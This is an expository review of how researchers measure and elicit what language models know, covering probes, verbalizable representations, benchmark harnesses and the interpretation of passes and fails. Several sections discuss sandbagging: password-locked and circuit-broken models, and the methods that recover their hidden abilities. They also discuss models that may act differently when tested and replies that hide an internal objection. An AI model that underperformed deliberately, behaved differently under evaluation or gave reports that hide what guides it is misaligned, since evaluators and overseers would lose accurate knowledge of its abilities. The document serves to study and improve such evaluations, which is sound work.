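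Mancoridis and her co-authors tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first defined a concept, then had to recognize examples, write its own and edit others. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For concepts the models had defined correctly, the researchers report a failure rate of 55% for recognizing examples and 40% each for writing and editing them. They call these failures potemkins, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In a separate test, models sometimes wrote an example of a concept and then answered that it was not one.

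*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also define concepts they can't apply. This is true, but the study's argument depends on whether models make mistakes that people don't, and comparing error rates alone can't settle that. The post also objects that the study inflates its failure rates by computing them as 2 × (1 − accuracy). The doubling gives a reasonable scale, on which a model that guesses between two options scores 100%, but it means that a 55% failure rate for recognizing examples corresponds to wrong answers only 27.5% of the time. The post describes one of the study's other measures, how often models reject their own examples, as valuable. This measure shows that a model contradicts itself even if people disagree about the right answer.

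### Whether children and models differ in opposite directions

In Clements and Perner's experiment, young three-year-olds looked at the correct exit but then named the wrong one. The models in SimpleToM correctly answered what Mary knew but then failed to use that answer. Children seem to use a belief before they can talk about it, while models seem to do the reverse.

This contrast depends on two meanings of "implicit". Gu and colleagues call the use of a belief implicit because the model must infer the belief without being asked about it. But they still ask the model what Mary will do, so all three of their questions are explicit measures, unlike a child's unprompted look. In the studies of wording, "implicit" has a third meaning. A passage is explicit if it contains "thinks" and implicit if it contains an action verb, although reading a model's probabilities is an implicit measure in both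 cases.

SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do has the same form as "Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?" Both require predicting what someone will do based on what they don't know. The spoken question that three-year-olds fail is therefore an applied question in SimpleToM's terms. Asking whether Mary is aware of the mold is equivalent to asking whether Maxi knows that the chocolate has moved. If children grasp ignorance before false belief, as most researchers think, then children and models succeed in the same order on comparable questions.

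Ackerman's game resembles the toy-fetching task, since in both the subject has to act on another person's mistake. Young children did worse on the toy-fetching task than on ordinary spoken questions, a difference in the same direction as the models'. A closer counterpart to the child's look would be the probability a model gives to Mary paying for the chips when the story continues without a question.

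## Drawing out what a model knows, and when to trust a pass or a fail

A language model that gives a wrong answer may still contain the right one. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read information from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). They also use elicitation, which means changing the test conditions, for instance by adding worked examples or letting the model reason before it answers. Both methods can uncover knowledge that a plain question misses, but they can also lead researchers to credit the model with something they introduced themselves.

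### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that puts a model's outputs and a probe's readings on one scale. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Scores unrelated to correctness would give a K of about 0.5. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

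They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Their external scores were the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to separate right from wrong answers.

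One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Generating it | Replying "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
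| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe orders every pair correctly, although none of its scores reaches 0.5. As a yes-or-no judge it would have rejected both correct answers.

The probe beat all the external scores for every model and every type of question, by a relative 40% on average. At that gap, if the best external K were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than the other external scores, so these models could recognize some answers that they were unlikely to produce.

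In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 63% of the time, so most of these answers must have been less likely than that.

The 9% is about one in six of the questions on which every attempt failed. That is more surprising the more wrong answers the correct one was ranked against. The Volvo question had four wrong answers, and a probe that ranked at random would do as well if every question had five. With a hundred wrong answers per question, it would succeed about 1% of the time.

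The probe also has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labeled examples, which the external scores didn't use. The gap could shrink if researchers first used the same examples to train the model itself to judge answers.

### What a probe may have learned

A successful probe may have learned the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from a model's activations. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which label goes with which word. A probe's success on a real task is evidence about the model only if its accuracy is much higher there than on the control task.

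Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training, and a linear probe can compute little on its own. But it might learn which answers tend to be right, for example that a famous record label is more likely to be correct than an obscure one. Researchers could check by pairing the same candidate answers with a different question of the same type. If the probe still scored the originally correct answers higher, it would be ranking them without regard to the question.

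Almost anything counts as knowledge if there is no limit on how much work the method for extracting it may do. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines a model's implicit knowledge as everything an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities. By that standard, a model that can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones has implicit knowledge of perfect play, and so does a rulebook, because a program with unlimited time could use either one to search every possible game.

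A probe may also detect real information in the model other than whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two. When asked about someone it has hardly encountered, it may just produce a likely city. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the name.

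In a Llama model, existing detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random error, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it would have answered wrongly, it declined 82% of the time for unassociated errors and 33% for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

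An overall score can hide this weakness, because only 16% of the Llama model's errors were associated errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on those and 0.90 on the rest would score 0.85 overall.

The finding casts less doubt on Gekhman's study than on detectors in general. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so a signal that the model recognizes the subject would not help to choose among them. A signal for how strongly each answer is associated with the subject would help, but in the Volvo example the probe ranked BMW, the strongest association, near the bottom. That is only one example, and nobody has yet reported how K changes when all the wrong answers are strongly associated with the subject.

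### Changing the information and watching the output

An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To show that the model uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes as predicted. Deleting it gives weaker evidence, because damage to a network can spoil an answer for many reasons.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal activity that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They treat activity along these directions as what the model can put into words. When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although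 the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with activity for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model.

They also used this method to examine probes. They built a probe for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions and split it into a verbalizable part and the rest. The verbalizable part accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of questions. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the verbalizable part fixed. So most of what the probe detected was information about the right concept that had little influence on the answer.

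### Whether to trust a model's report

The same experiments bear on how far to trust what a model says about itself. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think of a sport and name it, the representation of "soccer" was active just before the reply, and replacing it with "rugby" changed the reply to rugby. They then split the representations of many such concepts into a verbalizable part and the rest, as before. Swapping the verbalizable part put the new word among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. So the reports depended on representations inside the model and were not made up on the spot.

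A model's report can be accurate without describing what guides its behavior. In one test, Claude read a passage with lines of a fixed width and, when asked how long the lines were, answered 46. After researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties within the internal activity it could put into words, it answered 65. When Claude continued the passage instead, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in that activity and the swap made no difference. In another test, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language Claude named but not the language in which it continued a Spanish passage. "Spanish" was active during both tasks, so its presence alone did not show that the model was using it.

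This resembles the earlier case of children who push a ball correctly but misjudge the speed it needs. It might also explain why models' answers about grammar hardly track the probabilities they assign to sentences, since Claude could still judge whether sentences were acceptable after the researchers suppressed its most active verbalizable content. The two studies tested different models, so the connection is a guess.

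What a model leaves out of its reply is also weak evidence. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of goals, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then began Claude's reply for it with the option it had not chosen. The word "BUT" became active inside the model, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for that option, so someone who read only the reply would have found no objection.

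The method mainly captures concepts with single-word names, and the researchers acknowledge that some of its readings make no sense. Because they defined the directions by their effect on output, the directions were bound to have some link with reports. The results on reasoning and on the tasks that the swaps left unchanged are more informative. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

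### Revealing an ability or supplying it

When elicitation improves a model's score, the researcher has to ask where the improvement came from. A few worked examples can show a model the format and kind of answer expected, but not the answers to hundreds of unrelated factual questions, so if the model starts to get these right, it probably already knew the answers. But if the correct answers all follow one pattern, the model can learn the pattern from the examples. This may have happened when a solved example helped models predict what an unaware shopper would do. Researchers can guard against this by varying the correct answers.

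Letting a model reason before it answers gives it more computation and somewhere to store intermediate results. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed much of the verbalizable activity in Claude, its scores on math problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. Writing seems to have replaced some of the internal storage. Success with written reasoning is therefore little evidence of what the model can do in a single step. The wording of the prompt also matters, because a prompt that lists the steps may supply the hardest part of the solution, while "Think step by step" adds nothing about the problem.

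Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, even if the model is only guessing. With two options, five guesses will include a right answer 97% of the time. Someone then has to pick out the correct attempt, and if that person already knows the answer, they supply the knowledge the model lacks. In Gekhman's study, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing from 1,000 attempts by the probe's score raised this to 23.7%, while a judge who knew the answers could have reached 44.3%. Adding the correct answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it raised the probe's figure to 32.0%. That last increase measures recognition, because the researchers had supplied the answer.

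Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model something new as well as reveal what it already knew. We can help distinguish the two by looking at what the training data contain and how many examples the model needed. If a model begins to answer chemistry questions after training on a few dozen history questions, it must already have known some chemistry. If it needed thousands of chemistry questions, it may have learned the subject from them.

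### Recovering abilities that researchers have planted

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding an ability that they know a model has. They train the model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without it. The result is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score).

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that brings it to 55% has recovered half of the hidden ability.

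In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven models by adjusting their internal activity, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random adjustments of the same size recovered nothing. An adjustment fitted to school science questions also unlocked knowledge of an unrelated subject, so the adjustment can't have supplied the answers.

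Planted information can test methods of reading activations in the same way. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports a method for finding a secret word in the activations of a model trained to hint at the word but never state it. The method matched a specially trained reader but needed no training, so it is less open to the objection that the method itself had learned the task.

Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which compares several methods on versions of the open model Mistral. Some had a password lock. Others were "circuit-broken", meaning that further training disrupted the internal activity on which the hidden ability depends. The table gives accuracy, not the share recovered:

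| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning the reply for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

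Five examples worked better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models, but much worse on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning results also varied widely from run to run. The two studies may have trained their models differently, and "fine-tuning" covers many procedures, so neither study shows how well it works in general. A tester who tried only one of these methods could have judged an ability weak or missing when another method would have brought it out.

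Most experiments of this kind lack a useful control, which is to apply the same method to a model that never had the ability. If that model's score rises as much as the locked model's, the method is teaching the ability rather than drawing it out.

### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must learn without instructions. A harness is the software that presents the games to the model and controls what the model can remember.

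On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores came from different levels of reasoning effort as well, but the gap is large at every level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
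|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already blamed memory for its models' low scores. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded an earlier model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's diagnosis.

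The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can learn these games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, because the harness preserves the model's own work and adds nothing about the games. The 62.7% is therefore poor evidence that Astra can't learn the rest. It measures how well the model does when it must decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions as every other company's models.

Whether note-taking is an irrelevant task demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and in that view choosing good notes is part of the ability being tested. The Provider Adapter harness seems better for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows that Astra is a general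 intelligence, since the games are a narrow set with fixed rules.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now distinguishes the two harnesses.

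### Reading a pass and a fail

A pass supports the claim that the whole system, including its prompt, tools and settings, can give the required response under the tested conditions. That claim also needs evidence that guessing, a fixed preference for one option or help from the researcher can't explain the score. A pass does not show that the system can give a different kind of response. For example, a probe that ranks answers correctly does not show that the model will produce the right one, just as a toddler's long look at an empty doorway does not show that she could have opened the correct door.

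A fail shows only that the system did not respond correctly under those conditions. To conclude that it lacks the ability, a tester needs to know how often the method detects the ability when it is present, which can be estimated by planting abilities in models and counting how many the method finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and the method wrongly reports the ability in 5% of models that lack it. A fail lowers that chance to about 10% if the method finds 90% of planted abilities, but only to 39% if it finds 40% of them.

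These estimates are probably optimistic, because a lock that researchers add with brief training may be easier to undo than a failure that arises on its own. Le and colleagues found that an adjustment fitted to one kind of lock did not work on others. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

A test for deployment should require the same kind of response that the model will have to give in use. If a company wants a model to answer factual questions from the public in one reply, the relevant figure in Gekhman's study is the 21.2% for default answers, because customers don't benefit from knowledge that the model leaves out of its reply. If an expert will check a list of suggestions, accuracy over several attempts matters more, provided that the test includes the expert's mistakes. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses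 in its own products, which is the right way to predict how those products will perform. For a developer who plans to run Astra with only its own notes, the relevant figure is the 62.7% instead.

Tests for a dangerous ability should go beyond the ordinary settings, because people who might misuse a model can try many prompts, sample repeatedly, and fine-tune it if they have its weights. Whether fine-tuning reveals the ability or teaches it matters less here, since the user ends up with it either way. Testers should try at least the methods these users could use, and report which ones failed to draw out the ability and how well each had recovered abilities deliberately planted in a model.
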